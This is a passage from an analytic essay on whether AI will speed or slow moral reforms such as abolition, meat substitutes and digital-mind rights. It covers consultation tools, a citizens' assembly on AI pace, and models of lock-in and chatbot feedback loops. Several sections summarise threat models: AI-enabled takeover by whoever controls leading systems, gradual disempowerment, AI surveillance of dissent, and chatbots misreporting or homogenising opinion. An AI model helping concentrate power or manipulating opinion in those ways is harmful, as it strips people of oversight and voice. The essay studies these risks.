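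The largest American example is in Bowling Green, Kentucky. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county government asked people what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*. Government Technology reports 7,890 participants. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) records about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes, or roughly 130 per participant. Google's Sensemaker tool sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and measured how much people agreed on each.

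A local official told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy, so reaching about a tenth of the city's residents was an achievement. Those residents chose to take part, though, whereas a citizens' assembly picks its members by lot. Google Cloud, which sells the software, reports in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that the software saved an average of 28 days of staff work.

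The results fed into the county's long-term plan, but that doesn't mean they changed any decisions. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action on the results the real test. The popular ideas included parks, housing and public transport, and none of them required people to give up a practice they profit from.

The British government has measured its tool, Consult, more carefully. Consult uses AI to find the themes in written responses to official consultations. Its first live use was in a Scottish consultation on rules for cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, where it sorted more than 2,000 responses to six questions. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* says officials who checked by hand agreed with most of its choices. The Scottish Government announced a bill on 6 May 2025, before publishing its reply to the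 consultation. The UK government said the responses would inform the bill's content.

A larger test covered the review of the water industry in England and Wales, which drew more than 50,000 responses. PublicTechnology reports that Consult sorted them in two hours for £240 and that experts spent 22 hours checking the result. The technology department says this "helped to speed up" the decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat. This does not show that the decision would have been different without the tool, and abolishing a regulator also takes an act of Parliament.

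In that test, the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. These figures aren't directly comparable, because agreeing with either of two groups is easier than agreeing with a particular one. If every response got a single label, the figures imply that the tool's average agreement with the two groups was between 60% and 69%, still a little higher than the groups' agreement with each other.

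The department projects savings of 75,000 staff days a year. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a UK government page, puts the number of public consultations at about 500 a year, so the projected saving is about 150 staff days per consultation, or six weeks' work for a team of five. That would be useful to officials, but it is a tiny part of a reform lag that lasts decades.

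Saving six weeks could still matter if a deadline is close, though nobody can tell in advance when it will. Macron dissolved the National Assembly nine days before its planned vote on the 2024 bill. A slightly faster timetable would at least have got the bill through that vote. Similarly, earlier evidence might have got the British slave trade debated before the war with France.

Larger uses in 2026 have not yet dealt with contested moral laws either. In Japan, a party founded in 2025 by the engineer Takahiro Anno collects policy ideas online, and its lawmakers may submit those that enough citizens support. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes many of its bills as small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men.

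People who want to stop a reform can use the same tools. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), political scientist David Altman describes political groups using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. If writing a thousand plausible objections takes almost no effort, officials may need AI just to keep up with the responses. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

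### An assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious current proposal would use a citizens' assembly to help slow AI. This could delay lock-in and so give slow campaigns for moral reform more time to finish, though it would not make the reforms themselves any faster.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI development should slow down, and Sam Altman agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, explains why agreement isn't enough. Each company fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other, so "If we slow down, China wins" becomes the main argument against binding domestic rules.

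Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare. Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A rival that thinks the other will slow down with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from slowing down, so it will slow down without being forced when *p* is above 0.6. Families who gave up footbinding together faced much the same choice.

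On this view, the rivals need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. Amodei and Altman have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and states.

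Much depends on whether the comparison is right. If racing while the other side slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, each rival would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, and no witness could change that. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligent AI will dominate the rest probably sees the payoffs this way. An assembly might change that belief, but it would have to persuade a few leaders who have no obligation to listen.

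The assembly would also lack a mandate, since no electorate would have authorised it and no state would have to obey it. In an August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that an earlier plan has this weakness. That plan would start with an online consultation run by AI, add live online discussions among people, and end with national assemblies and a global one. The result would carry weight through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, and Landemore admits that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily. The French and Irish assemblies had governments waiting for their advice, and the law still took between 20 and 39 months.

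Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting values, including how much risk to accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. In Xiyue's view, they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident or responding to an emergency. Decisions about the pace of AI involve both kinds of question. An assembly could decide how much danger is tolerable, but experts would still have to assess how dangerous a particular model is.

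Landemore worries about control by the companies too. The August plan would rely on their chatbots for its first stage because no others reach about a billion people each. Landemore cites an Economist investigation, which found that the answers of leading AI models often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries, and are sometimes more secular or individualist than any society. Summaries written by such models could misreport what people told them.

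Companies can also ignore the public's answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts.

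## How AI could loosen or tighten economic and political constraints

Most of the time that France's assisted dying law needed went to politics rather than deliberation. Many earlier reforms also stalled after the public had heard the arguments, while owners protected their income or governments saw no need to act. AI could loosen or tighten these constraints. It might make a harmful practice unprofitable, or make society rich enough to buy out the people who profit from it. It might also leave ordinary people with less bargaining power. Good data exist on whether substitutes are making one practice unprofitable, but most of the other claims rest on argument.

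### Substitutes for farmed meat

A cheap substitute can end a practice without persuading anyone that it is wrong, as factory thread may have done to footbinding in inland China. Farmed meat looks like a good candidate for this kind of change. It is hard to campaign against because nearly every voter buys it, but buyers give up nothing by switching to a product that tastes the same and costs less.

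The Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) gives figures for plant-based products in 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to farmed meat, so it has no reason to make these products look worse than they are.

| Measure | 2025 | Comparison with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of plant-based beef, US | 8% above beef | 14% above beef |
| Price of most plant-based foods, US | Two to four times the animal version | Slightly smaller gap for meat |
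| Sales of plant-based meat and seafood, US | $1 billion, just under 1% of meat sales | Down 10% |
| Sales of plant-based meat and seafood, worldwide | $6.6 billion | Up 8%, or 4% after inflation |

The price gap between plant-based and conventional beef narrowed mainly because conventional beef became more expensive. American sales of plant-based meat fell anyway, while the number of conventional meat and seafood items sold rose by about 1%. Price may still matter, since plant-based beef is only part of the category and most other substitutes still cost far more than the products they replace. But shoppers also name taste as a main barrier, which lower prices won't fix.

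Sales of plant-based food look better in Europe. Mishra (2026) reports that they grew in Germany, Italy, France and Spain in 2025 but fell in Britain and the Netherlands. Astley, in *Europe’s plant-based food retail market grows as prices become more competitive*, credits the growth to narrower price gaps across six countries.

Worldwide sales of plant-based meat have tripled since 2015, but from a very low base. In a market of constant size, a product that starts with a 1% share takes about a hundred years to reach half the market if its sales grow 4% a year, and about 21 years if they grow 20% a year. To shorten the lag much, AI would have to raise annual growth from something like 4% to something like 20%.

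AI doesn't seem to have lowered prices much yet. The Good Food Institute's examples come mostly from research. The company Shiru used AI to design a fat for plant-based foods, and other researchers used machine learning to tune a freezing method that gives plant-based chicken its fibres. The institute also wants much more shared data on ingredients and recipes, and a shortage of data would hold back AI as well as food scientists.

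In the best case, AI speeds up the search for ingredients and processes so much that meat substitutes soon taste as good as meat and cost less. This forecast leaves out how AI might also lower costs for livestock farms. If a substitute costs twice as much as chicken and AI cuts the cost of both by 30%, the substitute still costs twice as much.

### Bans on cultivated meat

A promising substitute also gives the industry it threatens a reason to fight, and the fight can start early. Florida banned the sale of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in May 2024, and its governor, Ron DeSantis, promised that "we will save our beef", according to WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed. RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* counts eight states that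 restrict making or selling cultivated meat, including South Dakota, which passed a temporary ban, and 23 with labelling rules for alternative proteins.

Legislators in seven US states banned cultivated meat before it had many customers (Quartz, *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*). Mississippi's legislators passed their ban unanimously, with penalties of up to three months in jail. In March 2026, European policymakers agreed to stop makers of meat alternatives from using the word "meat" and 31 related terms.

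American courts have mostly left state bans on lab-grown meat in place so far. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that federal poultry law does not override Florida's ban. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026), Judge Andrew Brasher compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat. Reformers may find the comparison uncomfortable, because the power that lets a state ban a food produced cruelly also lets it ban that food's replacement.

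A second challenge relies on constitutional limits on how far states may favour their own producers. DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026) quotes a lower-court judge who wrote that Florida might have to show a legitimate purpose that it could not achieve in a less discriminatory way. DeSantis's promise about beef could help the plaintiffs in this challenge. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026), written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that a similar case against Texas may proceed.

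Manufacturers helped British abolition once they had wealth and votes, but makers of meat substitutes are not in that position. Plant-based food companies raised $450 million worldwide in 2025, and other firms bought at least 19 of them. AI could make cultivated meat cheaper, but that would not help sales in states that ban it.

### Whether wealth makes reform cheap

If AI makes society much richer, governments could more easily compensate the people who lose from a reform. With a government budget ten times larger, the £20 million that Britain paid slave owners would have been about 4% of a year's spending instead of 40%. But the owners might have asked for more. Ending a practice costs more if the practice becomes more profitable as the economy grows, so this argument works best for practices that AI does not make more profitable.

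Wealth might also make people more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that people usually get less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, whereas the value they see in helping others falls more slowly. Suppose a person gets √*x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on themselves and 0.001 units from each dollar they give away. The next dollar they spend on themselves adds about 1/(2√*x*) units, which falls to 0.001 when *x* reaches $250,000. A person with $100,000 would therefore give nothing away, while a person with $250 million would keep $250,000 and give away the other 99.9%.

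Today's billionaires don't behave like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total. A 5% return on that is $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. The $50 billion is a rough figure, based on an estimate that everyone with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022 and on the assumption that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, gave about a quarter of the money.

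The 6% figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. MacAskill and Moorhouse think giving could be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend. Some may plan to give much more later, but a campaign can't use money that a donor is still investing. Some donations also go to causes unrelated to reform, such as opera houses. And some selfish wants may never run out, like the desire for thousands more years of life or for a bigger art collection than a rival's.

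MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these figures are weak evidence about a far richer world. They expect the share of resources going to altruistic ends to grow, though not necessarily to more than half.

Forethought's later essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that who holds the wealth matters more than how much there is. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that each would prefer others to pay for.

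In the essay's model, a world spends $100 trillion on necessities, private projects and a shared moral good. People have identical tastes, and each values a dollar for their own projects five billion times as much as a dollar for the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Necessities | Private projects | Shared moral good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
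| 10 billion people who all contribute together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In the last row, each dollar a person contributes brings in ten billion dollars in total, which outweighs their five-billion-fold preference for their own projects. In the model, wealth alone does not lead people to fund any moral projects; it must also be widely shared, and there must be some way of making everyone contribute, such as taxes.

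The result depends on Forethought's assumptions about people's tastes. Forethought notes that people today can appear to spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, whatever it costs. If so, working together would not get them to spend a larger share on moral causes. But the model still shows a danger in relying on abundance, because AI might make the world richer while leaving fewer people in control of the money.

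### What people have to bargain with

Past reformers could put pressure on rulers partly because rulers needed the public. The gradual disempowerment argument, which Kulveit and colleagues set out, is that AI could remove that need without any coup or rebellion by machines:

1. States depend on their citizens to work, pay taxes, obey the law voluntarily, and serve in the army and police.
2. This dependence gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend political rights, since they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.
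3. If AI did most of the work, states could live on taxes from AI profits, and machines could replace many soldiers and officials.
4. Ignoring the public would then cost a government little, even if elections continued.

Strikes and boycotts would weaken for similar reasons. An employer with AI workers can keep operating during a strike, and consumers with a shrinking share of the economy's income matter less to sellers. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the American economy for over a century, so there is no past collapse in that share to study.

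The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on their citizens. Those two countries may illustrate the risk better, since their people live fairly well but have little say in government.

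Saudi Arabia's rulers abolished slavery only in 1962, and Oman's only in 1970. So a state that doesn't need its people can still reform, but the people can do little to speed it up. Norway, by contrast, was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens.

In Figueroa and Fouka's model of British abolition, a group joins the campaign once it has enough influence to make joining worthwhile. If AI took that influence away, the group would drop out even though it cared as much as before, which could slow the reform.

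Defenders of a practice would also lose leverage. A government that no longer needed farmers' taxes or votes could ban battery cages immediately, but whether it did would depend on what its leaders wanted.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

One reply is that handing over tasks does not mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose, for good, every realistic way to challenge decisions and revise the rules. This test is also useful for reform because a campaign against a practice needs those same ways of revising the rules, though the test can't predict whether people will keep them.

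*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more optimistic. On its account, people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments can direct money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but they worry that politicians will rely on AI to draft and interpret the law and will have fewer reasons to do what voters ask.

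The most developed reply is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as organised resistance. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

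Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while employers still need workers.

Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. If some countries kept responsive governments, reforms could begin there and spread, as abolition did from Britain. Early protests have taken place, but the claims about who would eventually win rest entirely on analogy.

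### Surveillance and concentrated power

Kulveit and colleagues think automated security forces would weaken two further checks on governments. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that mistreats people too badly risks losing its own forces, and individual officers can refuse an order. States could also use AI to monitor far more people, more accurately, and to break up protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues base this part of their argument on what the technology could make possible, not on measurements of its effect on dissent.

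Campaigns are easiest to stop while they are small. Britain's abolitionists almost stopped meeting in the 1790s, when no government could read all their letters, as one with AI might. A reform lag might not reflect this harm, because it is counted from when critics first organize, and a state that broke up every group of critics would leave no starting date.

In the best case, AI would help campaigners more than it helped the police. A few volunteers could use it to translate leaflets, check official figures and run a national campaign at very little cost. But governments can usually afford more AI than volunteers can, and they can make a campaign illegal.

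Private control of AI raises a similar problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that whoever controlled the most capable systems might be able to take over. Legislatures would not speed up to match, so if technology advanced at ten times its present pace, a 50-year delay in reform would span as much technological change as 500 years does now.

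Concentrated power might shorten reforms. China's emperors failed to abolish footbinding in 1665, but a ruler with AI to enforce the ban might have succeeded. Such a ruler could also bring a practice back just as quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more doubtful, and in the model of moral public goods a single ruler spends nothing on the shared good.

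As safeguards, Forethought proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping the best AI available to many parties, and designing new institutions early. It expects agreements to share power to be possible only before one party has won, presumably because a winner would have little reason to sign one.

Concentration could also change the generational constraint. New AI models replace old ones within months, so if people took some of their moral views from AI, opinion might shift much faster than through generational turnover. But Jedlička suggests that a company's early choices about training and rules may leave lasting traces in later models. New models would then bring few new ideas, and AI could keep opinion from changing, a possibility researchers have tried to simulate.

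### Who profits from digital minds

AI may also create a practice that needs reforming. Digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences or interests of their own, may never exist, but if they do, people will have strong incentives to mistreat them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who pursue only their own interests could create beings with poor or even bad lives, such as digital servants. The servitude might be wrong even if designers made these beings enjoy it.

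The companies that make AI would probably have the most to lose from reform, since they sell its labour. A law that let digital minds refuse work, or limited copying and deleting them, would raise the cost of almost everything these companies sell. Their customers would have a stake too. Most members of Parliament in 1833 had no recorded tie to slave-owning, but in an economy that ran on digital minds, almost every legislator and voter would have some tie to their labour.

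The companies would also control much of the evidence. Independent scientists could test whether hermit crabs avoid shocks, but a company decides how to train its model to talk about its own experience and how closely outsiders may examine the model. Anyone who asked an AI moral adviser about digital minds would be asking a product whose maker had a financial interest in the answer.

Companies might sometimes benefit from treating AI models better, since doing so could attract customers and staff if it cost little. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025. But cheap improvements are a poor test of whether companies would still treat models well when doing so cut into profits.

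There is no agreement that any present AI system has interests to protect, so all of this remains a matter of argument. Forethought wants work on the rights of digital beings to start now because there may be little time later. The industry's growth is another reason to start early, because each year more companies and customers will depend on AI labour and have more to lose from restricting it.

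## Calculations and simulations of reform under AI

The risk that laws for digital minds will come too late is one case of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. Simple arithmetic can show how it would affect a reform lag, and several research groups have built models of how AI might change moral views. These calculations and models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions make AI look helpful or harmful, and they provide little evidence about how fast reform will go.

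### Technology speeds up and people don't

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their scenario, people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But people would not think, talk or learn any faster, and elections and terms of office would stay on the same schedule. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time.

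They expect AI advisers to help people decide well under this pressure. But they think treaties and new institutions might still take years to negotiate, even with superintelligent help. They also expect science to speed up unevenly, most in fields like mathematics that need only reasoning or simulation, and less in fields like drug development that need slow experiments. A reform campaign seems closer to drug development, because it has to wait for votes and court rulings, and sometimes for opponents to die.

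According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether automating AI research could greatly speed up AI progress. Forecasters in one pilot study estimated that even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, there would be an 18% chance that six years of progress would happen in two.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a reform goes through several stages, one after another. If AI makes each stage faster by some factor, the new lag is

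new lag = *L*₁/*s*₁ + *L*₂/*s*₂ + *L*₃/*s*₃ + …

where *L*₁ is the present length of the first stage, *s*₁ is its speed-up, and so on. The table applies this to an invented reform that takes 150 years from the first organised critique.

| Stage | Years now | Argument 10 times faster | Other stages 1.5 times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Organising | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Legislating | 30 | 30 | 20 |
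| Generational change | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 114 | 77 |

Making argument ten times faster saves 36 years. Even if argument took no time, the reform would still need 110 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies whenever only part of a job gets faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from chip design. If a stage takes a fifth of the total time, making it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1.235 times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to office work with AI, where the slow part is human thought.

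In the example, speeding up the other three stages by half saves about as many years as speeding up argument tenfold. A modest improvement to organising and law-making could therefore shorten reform as much as a much larger improvement in persuasion.

The result depends mostly on how the 150 years are divided among the stages. That division is invented, and the formula can't be used to work out which division is right for the next reform. Someone who thinks a lack of good reasoning was the main obstacle might assign argument 100 of the 150 years, and a tenfold speed-up would then cut the total to 60. In British abolition, by contrast, gathering evidence and rousing the public took about five of the 51 years, so doing that ten times faster would have saved about four and a half.

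AI could also slow a stage down. If longer lives doubled the time generational change takes, from 30 years to 60, the total with fast argument would be 144 years instead of 114, and nearly all the time saved would be lost.

Wang points out that the stages of real projects overlap, so a project's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Speeding up a step that isn't on this path saves no time. The next table uses the same four stages.

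| How the stages overlap | Years now | Argument 10 times faster | Other stages 1.5 times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 150 | 114 | 77 |
| Generational change runs alongside argument | 120 | 110 | 73 |
| All four run at once | 50 | 50 | 33 |

If generational change runs alongside argument, faster argument saves only ten years, because campaigners still have to wait for older opponents to die. If all four stages run at once, the lag is as long as the slowest stage, organising, so faster argument saves no time.

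The table also suggests using AI to make the stages of reform overlap. Overlapping argument with generational change shortens the lag from 150 years to 120, even though no stage gets faster. Campaigners might gain more by using AI to draft bills and recruit members while the argument is still going on than by using it only to argue better.

If technology advanced ten times faster throughout, even the shortened 114-year lag would contain as much technological change as 1,140 years at the old pace. That figure is probably too high, because MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a century of progress in a decade, not for a century at that speed. One fast decade followed by a return to the old pace would give 204 years' worth of change. In either case, new harmful practices would have time to appear and gain defenders while people were still campaigning against the old one.

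Rapid technological progress would help some campaigns, though. If a reform depends on a cheap substitute, as ending meat production may, AI could shorten the research stage more than any other.

### A race with lock-in

Suppose that lock-in has the same chance of happening every year, whatever campaigners do, and that no reform is possible afterwards. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chance that a reform finishes first is

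exp(−0.02 × lag)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The next table gives this chance for the three lags in the example, at three levels of risk.

| Yearly risk of lock-in | 150-year lag | 114-year lag | 77-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 55% | 63% | 73% |
| 2% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 4% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

At a 2% yearly risk of lock-in, fast argument doubles the chance of success, but the reform would probably still fail. Halving the yearly risk to 1% would raise the chance of success for a reform with a 150-year lag from 5% to 22%, about the same as cutting the lag to 77 years. Delaying lock-in can therefore help a slow reform as much as speeding it up.

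AI could also raise the risk. If it cut the lag from 150 years to 114 but pushed the yearly risk above about 2.6%, the reform would be less likely to succeed than without AI. With a lag of 77 years, the break-even risk is about 3.9%.

An annual lock-in risk of 2% is pessimistic, since it implies an 86% chance of lock-in within a century. An annual risk of 0.4% implies a chance of about a third. That loosely matches MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by a third this century, if we assume that lock-in is the only cause of the fall.

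The assumption that the risk is constant matters more than the figure used for it. Many people who worry about lock-in expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of AGI. Suppose lock-in comes either in 20 years or never. If it comes, a campaign fails whether it has 150, 114 or 77 years left, so the time saved makes no difference. But saving six years could rescue a campaign with 25 years left. Under this assumption, AI would do the most good by helping to finish reforms that are already well advanced.

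### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Lock-in need not begin with a seizure of power. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled how it might grow out of ordinary chatbot use without anyone intending it. In their model, one AI and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity:

1. Each user makes their own imprecise measurements and forms a belief.
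2. The AI combines all the users' beliefs into one and reports it to everyone.
3. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains that user's own belief.
4. The AI collects the updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

Users therefore count their own opinions twice, then four times, and so on. Whether this does lasting damage depends on whether

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

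Here *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The left-hand side is the factor by which the AI's expressed confidence is multiplied each time it passes through the users and back. At 1.1, confidence grows by 10% on each pass and is about 117 times as large after fifty passes, without any new evidence. The users' measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so they can't keep up, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. At 0.9, the repeated confidence fades and the group finds the truth.

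With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they acknowledge that people give each individual less weight as a group grows. If an AI gave each of a million users a weight of one millionth, users would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross the threshold.

The theorem is also limited because it proves only that the group's estimate will not settle exactly on the truth. The error could be small or large. The model assumes that users never talk to one another, that they never realise the AI is repeating their views, and that there is a true value to measure, which antirealists would deny for moral questions.

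If the model is roughly right, an AI that averages everyone's opinions would hinder the early critics of a practice, because it would present the majority view to them as if it were independent evidence against them. Once the critics were winning, the same feedback would help them.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted, on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, opinions on every question had bunched near one extreme in all eight runs. This is weak evidence about people because one model played every part, so its own tendencies may explain some of the agreement, and the simulated people received no new evidence.

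Qiu and colleagues' real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site that mirrored ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

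Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell after updates. Messages also show what people asked about rather than what they believed, so a user who stops asking about religion may still hold the same religious views. A year of data could show at most an early sign of lock-in.

Developers may be able to weaken the loop by training models to discount inherited reports, which directly addresses double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes simulations in which each of three rounds added one AI report and up to three human repetitions of it, none containing new evidence. The training cut three measures of error by an average of 65% to 91%, depending on the measure and the model.

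Mixing people with AI may also help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance. Still, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the loop on human behaviour "genuinely unknown", and that seems right.

### ProgressGym and the historical models that followed

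An earlier project aimed to build AI that would help values to improve instead of freezing them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected historical texts dated from 1221 to 2022. They used the texts to retrain versions of the language model Llama 3, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These 18 models stood in for the people of each century. The researchers scored every model on 19 aspects of morality and worldview, then set three tasks:

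- **Follow:** keep an AI's values close to those of each century in turn.
- **Predict:** bring the AI's values close to those of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** let the AI influence the simulated people, then check whether they end up closer to the values of later centuries.

The researchers compared two ways of training the AI. One retrained it on each century's opinions, and the other tried to extend the historical trend and train on the forecast. With the training technique that usually worked better, simple retraining scored 31.7 on Predict, compared with 31.3 for the best forecasting method. Forecasting scored higher on Coevolve, by 39.0 to 36.7, although retraining reached 38.6 there with the other technique. The researchers call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. The scores don't show that AI can anticipate moral change better than it can follow it.

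These results depend mostly on three assumptions. First, Predict and Coevolve count movement toward the values of later centuries as progress. The researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but this scoring rewards whatever values came next. An AI that moved eighteenth-century people toward nineteenth-century values would get credit for scientific racism as well as abolition.

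Second, the project uses the retrained models as stand-ins for people of the past. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text, and Qiu and colleagues found that their models reflected historical trends only to a limited degree. Almost all the retraining texts were in English.

Third, in Coevolve, the AI influences the simulated people only through retraining, first on the next century's answers and then on the AI's. These people don't earn income from the practice being reformed, and they have no parliament or parents. Each step lasts a hundred years, so a reform that took 20 years would look the same as one that took 80.

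Newer historical models deal with part of the second problem by learning only from old text. One of the largest, Talkie, learned from English texts published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people guess whether an AI, either Talkie or a modern model, would judge various situations good, bad or neither. Those who guessed Talkie's judgments became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral than people today.

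The experiment is about present-day opinion, and Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in the past believed. Talkie is only modestly good even at matching the style of a given decade, according to *Chronologic* (2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several historical models trained on texts that stop at dates between 1875 and 1930. Those dates all fall after slavery ended in Britain's colonies and the United States, so none of the models could stand in for a British voter of 1780.

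### Moral AI that loses its users

A model's predictions about moral progress depend heavily on its assumptions about what held people back. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a calculation with limited resources. A person can consider more beings or think further ahead about consequences, but only up to a point. Progress comes from using this capacity better or having more of it. AI that adds capacity should help, almost by definition, because the people in the model already want the best outcome and none would oppose a reform to protect their profits.

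Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model pairs of strangers who meet once and can each cooperate or cheat. In the paper's illustration, two cooperators get 3 points each and two cheats get 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they think at least half of the people they meet will do so.

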